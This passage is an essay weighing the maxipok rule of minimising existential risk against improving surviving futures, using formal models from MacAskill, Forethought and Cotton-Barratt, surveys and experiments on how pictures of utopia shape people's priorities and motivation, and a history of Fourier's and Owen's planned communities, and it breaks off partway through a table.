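Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* describes a future with plenty of value but says little about safety. Someone might instead hope that, within 300 years, nobody will be able to kill everyone, rule for ever or create minds that suffer, and that people will be free to find much better ways to live. A reader could hardly picture this future, but she would know what to work on, such as controls on dangerous weapons and limits on political power. Not everyone would accept it. Tomasik's nature lover would lose his simulated predators,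 and some people would consider the inspections needed to prevent such weapons themselves tyrannical.

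## Whether survival alone should be the priority: the formal models

Controls on dangerous weapons can conflict with limits on political power. Maxipok, the rule of making existential catastrophe as unlikely as possible, might resolve this conflict for someone with only a vague vision of a good future. It works if nearly every future without such a catastrophe is excellent, because the differences between those futures then hardly matter and she can leave them to her descendants. But if surviving societies could be anything from barely tolerable to magnificent, the differences between them may matter more than the risk of catastrophe.

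Bostrom recognised this condition. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, quotes his remark that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi call the sharp division Dichotomy. They define it as the claim that intelligent life from Earth will almost certainly add either close to no value or a very large amount of value to the universe, and that nothing we do can produce a result in between. They think Dichotomy is probably false, and that maxipok fails if it is.

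### Existential impact and trajectory impact

An action can improve the future by making catastrophe less likely, or by making the future better if no catastrophe happens. MacAskill and Assadi separate these effects with a formula. For an action x, let P<sub>x</sub> be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K<sub>x</sub> the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. P<sub>b</sub> and K<sub>b</sub> are the same quantities for a baseline in which somebody simply wastes the time or money. If a future after catastrophe is worth 0, the action changes expected value by

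P<sub>x</sub>K<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>K<sub>b</sub> = (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>).

They call (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> the action's existential impact and P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>) its trajectory impact. If Dichotomy is true, trajectory impact is always tiny, because all the good futures are about equally good. An action that does nearly as much good as possible must then do almost all of that good by preventing catastrophe.

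Their example of a conflict between the two is called Strong World Government. Small terrorist groups have become able to make biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future without this government is worth 1, forming it changes expected value by

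(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Under maxipok the world should form the government, although the expected value of the future is higher without it.

We can reach this answer without knowing how good the future is, because if it were a thousand times better, both terms would be a thousand times larger and their sum would still be negative. The answer depends on whether the government reduces risk by more than it reduces the future's value, in percentage terms. On these figures, it would be worth having if it reduced that value by less than 1%, or if the risk it removed were above 5%. Someone with a vague vision has a reason to think the future is very valuable, but can't tell whether a watchful world government would reduce that value by 5% or 0.5%.

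One such case does not refute a rule of thumb, as Cotton-Barratt argues in the comments on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. He says a heuristic cannot be true or false, and that we should ask how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics. He also wants practical guidelines for finding better actions, not only a proof that some exist. Maxipok could pass his test if few safety measures do large, lasting harm, or if nearly all surviving futures are about equally good.

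### Would nearly every surviving future be excellent?

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that any society good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. Their counterexample is an immortal dictator who rules the whole world. He might discover what is good and not care, or he might suspect that moral arguments would change his mind and make sure he never hears them.

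There is also an economic argument for expecting agreement. A rich person gains little from a hundredth house, but a hundredth hospital may save as many lives as the first. So once people are rich enough, anyone with even a weak wish to do good should spend nearly everything on doing good. MacAskill and Assadi answer that some selfish desires have no limit. One person may want to own as many galaxies as possible, and people who each want to be the richest can use any amount of wealth to compete. Generous people can also be wrong about what is good, so their spending may do little good.

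A commenter on *Against Maxipok* is more hopeful about people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. The commenter thinks such people could share evidence until they held similar moral opinions, and would then build similar futures. The commenter accepts that this fails for people with fixed aims, since no amount of information will reconcile someone who wants to help chickens with someone who wants to help cows. People who agree could also all be wrong, and the similar futures they built would then not be good.

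Another defence of Dichotomy is that excellence may be easy to reach because value has a ceiling. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at a time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Cooperation has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and artificial minds hardly suffer. Most of us would prefer a guarantee of this world to a gamble with a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If that preference is right, this world has a good part of all possible value, and many other surviving societies might come close to the ceiling too.

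This requires a ceiling low enough for most surviving societies to approach, yet high enough that we are not already near it. Suffering also seems to have no matching floor. Making a solar system full of beings in agony ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse. Humanity could reach roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems, so if one happy solar system is close to the ceiling, the worst possible future is more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would make survival bad in expectation, so people who held this view should hope for extinction.

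The same commenter doubts that huge numbers of people would live such lives, because those who preferred to die could end their lives. He makes an exception for suffering that somebody creates as a threat. But his argument does not apply to beings who cannot end their lives, such as today's farm animals. At odds of one in 10<sup>22</sup>, even a very unlikely exception would cause the problem.

Dichotomy might also be true for nearly the opposite reason, that excellent futures are extremely rare. Perhaps the best use of matter and energy produces thousands of times more value than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best product "valorium". A civilisation that made it would have an enormously good future, and almost any other future would be worthless by comparison.

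Some evidence suggests that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the light or sound itself, and pleasure may work the same way. MacAskill and Assadi ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by nearly ten neutral years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so preferring the ten years implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best experiences of one's life. They remain agnostic, since we may lack the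 imagination to judge.

Even if valorium exists, people may divide the universe among themselves. If a group that makes valorium controls a tenth of the stars and everyone else wastes theirs, the future achieves about 10% of the possible value; if the group controls half, it achieves about 50%. Slightly increasing the right group's share is therefore a trajectory change that doesn't require preventing a catastrophe. The commenter objects that with vast numbers of groups, the good and bad territories would average out, so survival until the division would matter most. Averaging would make the total easier to predict, but not necessarily high, and the rules people adopted before the division could still change the average.

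### How a pleasant world could miss most of the value

A society could also look excellent to its citizens and still be far from the best. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, asks how a common-sense utopia, where everyone is content, could lose most of its possible value. Past societies often failed to notice their worst wrongs, and the essay lists several questions on which a future society could make equally serious mistakes. The table gives four of these questions. On each, people with different moral views would regard opposite choices as the terrible mistake.

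| Question | A terrible mistake on some views | A terrible mistake on others |
|---|---|---|
| How many people should there be? | Keeping the population small, if total happiness is what matters | Creating vast numbers of barely happy people, if only lives above a certain quality add value |
| What rights should digital minds have? | Owning them like software, if they can be wronged | Giving them the vote, if human values are specially important and digital minds soon outnumber us |
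| What makes a life good? | Filling the world with blissful minds that have no friends or knowledge, if those things matter | Giving everyone rich and varied lives, if only happiness matters and simpler minds could have far more of it |
| Should we settle other stars? | Leaving them barren, if flourishing lives would make them better | Settling them, if they should remain a nature reserve |

Forethought calls a moral view "easygoing" if a wide range of futures come close to the best on that view, and "fussy" if only a narrow range do. Views on which value grows in proportion to resources are fussy about scale. On these views, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way but went no further would achieve about one 20-billionth of the achievable value. Views on which value has a ceiling can be fussy about suffering. Suppose value and disvalue are measured separately, each has a ceiling, and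 one happy solar system gets us more than halfway to the ceiling on value. Then one solar system's worth of misery also gets us more than halfway to the ceiling on disvalue. A civilisation that filled 10<sup>22</sup> star systems with happiness and one with misery would achieve less than half of the possible value.

One can avoid this by subtracting total misery from total happiness before applying the ceiling. But then adding one happy solar system to a universe with equal amounts of happiness and misery could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one. Forethought concludes that most plausible views are fussy, though it finds this surprising.

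### Value as a product

Forethought suggests that a single flaw can spoil a future because the future's value may be more like a product of several factors than a sum. If a society scores 0.7 out of 1 on each of six factors, such as happiness, freedom and the treatment of animals, its value is 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.12. A society that scores 1 on five factors and 0 on the sixth has no value. Individual lives can be a little like this. A woman who has money, friends and work she loves may get little from any of them because she is severely depressed.

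Forethought also works out a toy model with five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. The best feasible future, defined in the model as one better than 99.9% of futures, is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are at least half as good as that.

The result depends heavily on how we list the factors. If we split each of the six factors above in two, and the society scores 0.7 on all twelve, its value falls from 0.12 to 0.014 although nothing about the society has changed. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, points out that with hundreds of factors the average future would be almost worthless, so improving surviving futures would be astronomically more important than survival. The post says MacAskill understates this consequence,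 but it could equally be a reason to distrust the model. The post also objects that no factor can be negative, so the model leaves out futures worse than extinction. Some good things also seem to add to a society's value rather than multiply it, since a free and happy society with no music has lost something but is not worthless.

The factors may also not be independent. In his earlier essay *Beyond Maxipok*, Cotton-Barratt argues that a great future requires many correct decisions, too many to get right by luck. A society that gets them right must be good at making decisions, so it will probably get nearly everything else right too. Suppose wise societies score 0.95 on all six factors and the rest score 0.4. Wise societies are then worth about 0.74 and the others about 0.004, so the futures fall into two groups after all.

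This brings back something close to Dichotomy, but survival alone is still not enough. Alongside preventing catastrophe, Cotton-Barratt proposes aiming to put the future in the hands of people or institutions that reflect well and can correct themselves. He does not think we know enough yet to design them, and he fears a rushed attempt would leave out something essential. For now he suggests encouraging honesty, cooperation and the search for truth. These are easier to recognise than a perfect society, though a dictator could also claim to be promoting them.

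### Survival and flourishing compared

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) quantifies the choice between preventing catastrophe and improving the future we get if we avoid it. He calls the probability of avoiding a near-worthless future this century "Surviving", and the expected value of the future if we avoid one "Flourishing". The expected value of the future is roughly the product of the two. As an illustration close to his own views, he sets Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10% of the value of the best feasible future.

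Removing all the risk would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, a gain of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best would gain 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

The table shows how this ratio changes with the estimates. The first row comes from Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, who consider the range of figures reasonable.

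| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect flourishing ÷ gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

The comparison depends on which futures count as survival. Forethought counts any future worth more than 0.1% of the best feasible one. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a worthless future, a 72% chance of one worth 1%, and an 8% chance of one worth 91%. Surviving is then 80% and Flourishing is 10%, as in MacAskill's illustration. But a civilisation permanently stuck at 1% of its potential has lost nearly all of it, and Bostrom could fairly call that an existential catastrophe. If we count the 1% future as a catastrophe, Surviving drops to 8% and Flourishing rises to 91%. Preventing every catastrophe would then do more than a hundred times as much good as perfecting the remaining futures.

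The two counts describe the same prospects, so part of this dispute is about words. Cotton-Barratt defends a weaker form of Dichotomy on similar lines. He suspects that most permanent arrangements that keep us from the best futures would leave us with less than 10% of the possible value, which would make them existential catastrophes. If he is right, maxipok covers most of what MacAskill wants people to work on. But someone following it would have to recognise when a comfortable society was missing 99% of the possible value, which nobody can do with only a vague vision. The wide definition also does not affect Strong World Government, where the loss is only 5%.

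### Doubts about the value scale

The 10% figure for Flourishing has the startling implication that if common-sense utopia is worth less than 10% of the best future, we should give it up for a gamble that will probably kill everyone. This is because Forethought defines amounts of value by gambles, so a future worth less than 10% of the best is worse than a 10% chance of the best and a 90% chance of extinction.

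MacAskill finds gambles like this hard to accept. In Toby Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, he compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a 10% chance of one twenty times as large and a 90% chance of extinction. If value grows in proportion to size, the gamble has twice the expected value, yet he thinks choosing it would be problematic. He adds that views on which extra size adds less and less value also have serious problems, and that he has no positive view he is excited about. Lukas Gloor, another participant, says common-sense utopia appeals to him partly because people now alive could continue into it, and many of them do not want anything that requires a galaxy.

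Someone unsure which scale is right can average them, but the result depends on the method. In an example from Forethought, a person has equal confidence in three views, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 of the best feasible future. The plain average is about 0.53, but it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views, and the views can be put on a common scale in other ways. Forethought compares a cautious plan, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, and a bold one, with a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious plan is far better by one method, slightly better by another, and much worse by a third. Forethought leans tentatively towards methods that give more influence to views on which the best futures are vastly better.

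### Can anyone improve the far future on purpose?

A large problem is not a priority if nobody can do anything about it. Forethought says that if its argument fails, this is probably why. A single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules about digital minds or other star systems may need international agreement. Some people will oppose such rules out of self-interest, and work done decades in advance may turn out to be irrelevant. But Forethought points out that a decade ago there was almost nowhere to work on the danger of AI taking over, and now dozens of organisations work on it.

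Forethought guesses that improving flourishing is 10 to 100 times harder than improving survival but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so these factors roughly cancel. It also thinks the problem of flourishing is about 100 times larger. Taken literally, these guesses would put flourishing about 100 times ahead of survival as a priority, but Forethought concludes only that it is at least "in the same ballpark". That caution seems right, since every number in the comparison is a guess.

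A world where someone prevents a catastrophe was probably dangerous, and dangerous worlds may also be badly run in other ways. Forethought imagines that our world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. The averages are still 20% and 10%, but 95% of the preventable catastrophes would happen in the badly run world. Preventing a catastrophe therefore saves a future with average Flourishing of only 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% average across both worlds. This assumes that danger and bad government go together, which Forethought accepts is debatable.

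Improvements also have to last. At Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen observed that extinction is permanent, whereas changes to values and institutions may fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill answered that lock-in is quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. He expects it to come from advanced AI that enforces laws indefinitely, or from settlers whose star systems nobody can conquer. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he had not thought about it much.

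Their disagreement could reverse the conclusion about Strong World Government. If its authoritarian rule has only a 10% chance of being permanent and otherwise fades too soon to matter, the expected loss falls from 5% to 0.5%, and forming the government gains about 0.005 instead of losing 0.04. But if only extinction has lasting effects, we should focus on preventing extinction. Maxipok would then be too broad, because it also covers tyrannies that would fade by themselves.

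A change can also last for ever without being a predictable improvement. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* gives the example of immortality, which might entrench bad rulers or give people time to learn from their mistakes. Similarly, a space treaty signed now might prevent a better one later.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. Tyler John, a philosopher at the symposium, described trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified. Strong World Government shows that preventing extinction can also involve a power grab, but this is a good reason to prefer safety measures that leave power where it is.

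### Choices that need more detail

A vague vision is enough when a safety measure has no lasting downside. Storing masks for a pandemic, for example, makes extinction less likely without making any surviving society worse. Delaying a permanent decision also requires little knowledge of the best future. Governments could ban claims to other star systems for fifty years, or agree that a treaty on digital minds will expire unless they renew it. MacAskill's idea of viatopia is meant to guide such choices.

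People need a more detailed vision of a good future when safety measures reduce freedom or variety, because they have to compare the risk removed with the share of value lost. Most will find that comparison easy for a treaty that removes a 10% risk and requires a few laboratory inspections, but hard for one that removes a 1% risk and requires cameras in every home. A donor choosing between preventing a pandemic and improving political institutions needs a rough idea of how good an ordinary surviving future would be compared with the best one. If it is half as good, the two problems are of similar size, but if it is a hundredth as good, poor institutions could easily be the larger problem.

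People need the most detailed vision of a good future when they have to make a permanent decision and cannot put it off. The hope that the future could be wonderful will not help a parliament decide whether digital minds can vote. The parliament could do them a terrible wrong by refusing, or hand the future to minds that care about nothing we value by agreeing.

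## Experiments on whether a picture of the future changes priorities

The imaginary donors in the formal models work out what the future is worth and then act on the answer. Real people may do neither, and they could agree that humanity might have a wonderful future but still care more about hospital waiting lists. Psychologists have tested whether a vision of the future makes people feel that something is at stake and whether it moves them to act, but they know much less about whether it changes which problems people put first.

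### Parfit's comparison as an experiment

Parfit guessed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of the world's population than between that war and extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Most people ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last, as expected. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. They counted anyone who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

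With eight billion people alive, the first catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion and extinction would kill another 1.6 billion. A person who finds extinction uniquely bad must therefore think that losing humanity's future is worse than a further 4.8 billion deaths. That is a strong view, but 4.8 billion is far fewer than Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives.

The researchers randomly assigned each of 1,251 British people to one of five versions of the question. The control version listed only the three outcomes. A second version reminded people to consider the long-term consequences, and said that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died. A third said that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way". The other two drew attention away from the victims, by replacing the humans with zebras or making people sterile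 instead of killing them.

The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Group | Control | Zebras | Sterility | Long-term reminder | Very good future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| People whose main cause is existential risk | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

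These percentages leave out participants who ranked the outcomes in another order, but the pattern holds when they are included. Among all the British participants, 19% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the very good future.

The text gave hardly any detail about the promised future. It described a world with no wars, crimes, depression or sadness, far less suffering and far more happiness, but not how people would work, govern themselves or bring up their children. These few general phrases changed the majority view, which is good evidence that a vague vision can make people feel that something is at stake. The future also did not have to match people's ideal. Most people in this experiment thought it would be terrible to lose a world without sadness, although fewer than one in ten chose a life without any sadness when Hornsey and colleagues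 let people choose their ideal level of happiness.

It is less clear how much of the effect came from the quality of the future. Schubert and colleagues credit it with the rise from 50% to 77%, but the two versions differed in other ways. The reminder said that humanity could recover and have a long future, whereas the third version guaranteed both. The third version also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which would matter to anyone who shares Adams's loyalty to the human project. A version that guaranteed a long future much like the present would help to separate these causes. No version described a utopia in detail, so we cannot tell whether a detailed description would have had more or less effect than the general phrases.

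The participants also only had to suppose that the future would be very good. In a separate survey, 183 Americans expected, on average, that the future would be about as good as the present if humanity survived (4.5 on a scale where 4 meant "about as good" and 7 meant "much better"). Those who expected a better future also tended to think extinction worse (the correlation was 0.51). Anyone using a vision outside the laboratory therefore has to persuade people that it could come true, which is harder than asking them to imagine it.

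Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might find extinction uniquely bad if they thought about it more carefully. People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to hold this view, in both the British and the American samples. But they may also differ from others in many other ways, such as education. The 71 people who put existential risk first hardly needed the promise of a good future to find extinction uniquely bad, perhaps because they had already read the arguments or because this view had drawn them to the cause.

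### Bad, but not the first priority

People can think human extinction is uniquely bad and still want the government to spend its money on something else. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys and experiments run between 2022 and 2024. About two-thirds of the American participants and 70% of the Chinese participants said human extinction in the next 100 years would be bad. Most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad. In one American survey, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

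But when 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance, extinction came sixth, with an average rank of 5.3. Health care (2.6), poverty (2.8), education (3.5), homelessness (4.2) and law and order (5.1) ranked higher, and transport and car crashes ranked lower. Many people must have put extinction near the top and many near the bottom, because the standard deviation of its rank was 2.7, and an even spread over the eight places would have given only 2.3.

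The answers also depend on how the question is asked. In another of the American surveys, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". This was easier to agree with because respondents did not have to compare it with other priorities, such as hospitals.

One possible explanation is that people think extinction is too unlikely to be society's highest priority. Americans gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction this century, and a median of 30% for how high the chance would have to be before prevention should come first. In China the figures were 15% and 40%. Coleman and colleagues tried to lower this threshold in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. They first asked some participants how likely a disaster that killed everyone in a city of a million would have to be for its prevention to be society's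 highest priority. Then they asked all participants the same question about a disaster that killed all of humanity. The median answer was 9.5% among those who had considered the city first and 20% among the rest.

Their priorities hardly changed. Everyone said how they would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and each of five current issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The average was 0.64 for those who had considered the city and 0.54 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

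Coleman and colleagues conclude that people do not mainly set their priorities by comparing how likely extinction is with how likely it would need to be for preventing it to become a priority. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Considering the city reduced the share of people whose required risk exceeded their own estimate from 75% to 63%, a change of only about one person in eight. If each of those people had moved one point towards preventing extinction, the average would have risen by about 0.12, which is close to the actual rise of 0.10.

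In another experiment, the researchers gave some of the 568 American participants a 10-to-15-minute course on expected value. One example was a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands. Most of these participants solved the practice problems, and the researchers then told them to use the method for the remaining questions. Their average priority for extinction was −0.69, almost the same as the −0.68 of those who had not taken the course.

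But the course also reduced people's median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%. Someone who takes expected value seriously has a reason to give extinction less priority after more than halving her estimate, so the lower estimates may have cancelled out the effect of anything people learned about the importance of large stakes.

Neither of these experiments gave some people a better picture of the future than others. Schubert and colleagues did vary the picture, but they asked the public only which loss was worse, not what society should do about it. So it remains untested whether judging extinction worse leads people to give priority to preventing it. A fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers could promise a third of the participants a very good future in general terms, describe a particular utopia to another third, tell the rest nothing, and ask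 everyone to rank the eight issues.

However, people may rank extinction sixth for reasons that a better picture of the future would not change. Even without counting future generations, a 5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, so people who believe their own estimates already have a strong reason to rank it higher. Coleman and colleagues suggest that some people may feel they owe more to those who are suffering now, or may doubt that anyone can find ways to reduce the risk by much. Describing a wonderful future would answer neither concern. When participants rated reasons why extinction would be bad, three of the strongest did not depend on the future being glorious: that extinction would destroy all human progress, that we have a duty to protect future generations, and that people would die in pain.

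### Imagining an ideal society

Other experiments have tested whether a vision moves people to act. In an experiment with 201 Americans, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018, *Functions of Utopia*) asked some participants to write about their ideal society. These participants were more willing than a control group to help change society, for example by giving money, volunteering or talking to family and friends (an average of 4.76 versus 4.34 on a 7-point scale). They were also less satisfied with their current society and thought it less fair.

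A further experiment, with 197 Americans, suggests that the order matters. People who described their ideal society and then their present one became more willing to act. People who described them in the opposite order were no more willing than those who had not thought about an ideal society. The researchers think this is because the ideal becomes a standard, and the present then falls short of it. If so, someone who wants people to work on existential risk should describe the good future before the dangers. But each group had only about 40 people, and the researchers calculated afterwards that they had little more than an even chance of detecting a fairly small effect (0.3 standard deviations).

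There are two problems with applying this to existential risk. First, the participants wrote about their own utopias, so nobody had to like anyone else's. A public vision could have this advantage only by leaving readers to fill in the details, as Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* does when it asks them to remember their best moments. Second, the participants wanted to change society, whereas much work on existential risk aims to prevent its destruction. A person who has just noticed how unfair her country is might join a campaign for higher wages instead of one for safer laboratories.

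Fernando and colleagues compared green and high-tech cities and found that the high-tech city failed to motivate even the people who liked it. They think this is because people did not see what they could do to bring it about. Many people expect technology to advance whatever they do, but expect the environment to get worse unless people act. Most people also cannot contribute to advanced science. The green city made participants more confident that ordinary people could make a difference, and those with more confidence were more motivated.

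This is discouraging for existential risk. Coleman and colleagues asked people how much different groups could reduce the risk of extinction, and the average rating was 5.8 out of 7 for governments and 3.0 for typical citizens. Someone who thinks she can do nothing about engineered viruses is unlikely to start trying because she hears an appealing description of the future. She might do more if she also heard that governments can reduce the risk, and that her own representative was undecided about a bill to do so.

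### When imagining success reduces effort

A pleasant fantasy can also make people less inclined to act. Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, argue that people who enjoy a success in their imagination relax as if they had already achieved it. They ran four experiments with American students:

- **Shoes:** 164 women imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Some went on to imagine how much everyone admired them, and others to question whether the shoes were so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise when people prepare for effort, fell by 1.7 mmHg in the first group and rose by 0.2 in the second.
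- **A prize:** 50 students imagined an essay competition with a $200 prize. Those who pictured winning felt less energetic than those who pictured things going badly (2.18 compared with 2.75 out of 5).
- **The coming week:** 40 students imagined the next seven days. Those who pictured an ideal week felt less energetic than those who simply wrote down their thoughts about it (2.27 compared with 3.00 out of 5). A week later, they also reported having coped less well.
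- **An exam or a drink:** 80 students imagined either getting an A or drinking a glass of iced water. Among those who were not thirsty, blood pressure fell by 7.1 mmHg with the A and 1.6 with the water. Among thirsty students, it fell by 4.5 with the water and did not change with the A.

The last experiment suggests that a fantasy is most relaxing when it satisfies a need people feel strongly at the time. Few people feel a strong need for a good civilisation in the year 3000, so imagining one may do little harm to their motivation. The people whose motivation is at risk may be those who already worry a lot about extinction, because a comforting picture would relieve them most.

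All four fantasies were about the students' own lives. A later set of experiments concerned other people's problems, which makes it closer to existential risk. In *Positive fantasies dampen charitable giving when many resources are demanded*, Kappes, Sharma and Oettingen (2013) gave 81 students an article about people in Sierra Leone who could not get pain medication. Some students fantasized as positively as they could about the crisis being solved, and others described its solution factually. The researchers then asked the students whether they would give a charity either $1 or $25.

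| Request | Positive fantasy | Factual description |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 75% agreed | 55% agreed |
| $25 | 5% agreed | 29% agreed |

The difference for $1 could be chance. The $25 difference is larger than chance would usually produce, but with about 20 students in each group, it is one person compared with six. An experiment with 133 other students gave a similar result. When the charity had made little progress, students who had fantasised offered to volunteer an average of 0.06 hours a week, compared with 0.64 for students who had done an unrelated task. When the charity had made a lot of progress, both groups offered an average of a little over half an hour.

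Reducing existential risk is more like the $25 request and the charity that had made little progress, because it may require governments to give up profitable technologies and most of the work remains to be done. If these results carry over, the rapturous style of Bostrom's letter could raise less money than a plain statement that people would be free from war and much happier. In the first experiment, both groups of students thought about the same good outcome and differed only in how they thought about it. But nobody in these experiments imagined a far future, and the researchers told the students afterwards that they would not have to pay.

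Fernando and colleagues suggest that imagining a utopia made people in their experiments more willing to act because they compared the ideal society with their own, without being asked to, and so noticed how much remains to be done. A student who pictures a perfect week, by contrast, may not think about the obstacles. The result may also reflect the question people were asked. A general question about willingness to help is more like the request for $1, because saying yes requires almost nothing of people. Asking for a substantial donation after people had described their utopias would help show which explanation is right.

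### Vivid goals

In *A (Blurry) Vision of the Future*, Carton, Murphy and Clark tested whether a vivid goal works better than an abstract one. They put 186 full-time employees into online teams of three and asked each team to design a toy. Some teams read that the company's toys would "make wide-eyed kids laugh and proud parents smile", while others read that all its customers would enjoy them. Each team did the task twice, once with a single company value, such as teamwork, and once with nine.

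Seven children then rated from 0 to 100 how much they would want to play with each toy. The vivid vision raised the ratings by about 16 points when the teams had read only one value, but made no reliable difference when they had read nine.

Carton and colleagues think a vivid vision helps because everyone pictures a laughing child in much the same way, whereas a word like "enjoy" could mean many things. A team with the same picture in mind can coordinate better, unless a long list of values leads its members to interpret the picture differently. The experiment gives only weak support for this explanation, because teams that shared a goal coordinated hardly any better than the rest (the correlation was 0.06).

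The researchers found a similar pattern in Californian hospitals. Hospitals whose vision statements contained more concrete images had fewer heart attack patients who had to return within 30 days, but only if the hospital listed four values or fewer. The difference was about two patients per hospital per year. This may be because well-run hospitals write better statements, although the researchers controlled for each hospital's results in the previous year and many other differences.

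These results probably apply to small organisations that work on existential risk, since they too have to coordinate specialists. They are harder to apply to a vision for all of humanity, because people may not want the same future. The toy designers had no reason to object to a vision of laughing children, but many of Karnofsky's respondents were unenthusiastic about every detailed world he offered them. A vision that lists freedom, equality, happiness, knowledge and adventure may also share the weakness of a company with nine values, because each reader can decide that a different one matters most. This helps keep socialists and libertarians in the same campaign, but makes it harder for them to divide up the work.

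An organisation can avoid some of this difficulty by making its next goal vivid and leaving the distant future vague. A team that builds early warning systems for pandemics could picture a nurse who recognises a new virus in time to stop it. Its members would not need to agree on how people should live in a thousand years.

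## What history shows about blueprints and gradual reform

Reformers have long disagreed about whether to picture the next goal vividly and leave the distant future vague, as some teams do. Some nineteenth-century reformers drew up complete plans for a better society and tried to live by them. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels also wanted an entirely new society but refused to describe it. Other reformers dealt with one problem at a time and put off asking what the final society should be like, or never asked.

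### Communities built to a plan

In 1808 the French philosopher Charles Fourier published a plan for the ideal community, which he called a phalanx. As BackStory's *Segment from Heaven on Earth* recounts, he calculated that each phalanx should house exactly 1,620 people for a perfect balance of personalities. He also predicted that people would live to be 144. According to the historian Carl Guarneri in the magazine *Communities*, members would own shares in the phalanx and have a guaranteed minimum wage and support in sickness and old age. They would work in teams, change jobs about every two hours, and divide the profits between labour, capital and skill.

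Fourier wanted his first phalanx to live in a palace like Versailles. His American followers settled for farms with a few hundred people each. They started 29 phalanxes by Guarneri's count, most of them in the 1840s, and only eight lasted more than three years.

The Welsh industrialist Robert Owen had made a similar attempt in 1825, when he bought a village in Indiana and renamed it New Harmony. The table compares it with the three phalanxes that Guarneri considers most important.

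| Community | Years | Most residents | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Harmony, Indiana | 1825–27 | About 900 | Members could not agree on property or government, and Owen began selling the land |
| Brook Farm, Massachusetts | 1841–47 | 115 | Its farm and workshops earned too little, and fire destroyed its new main building |
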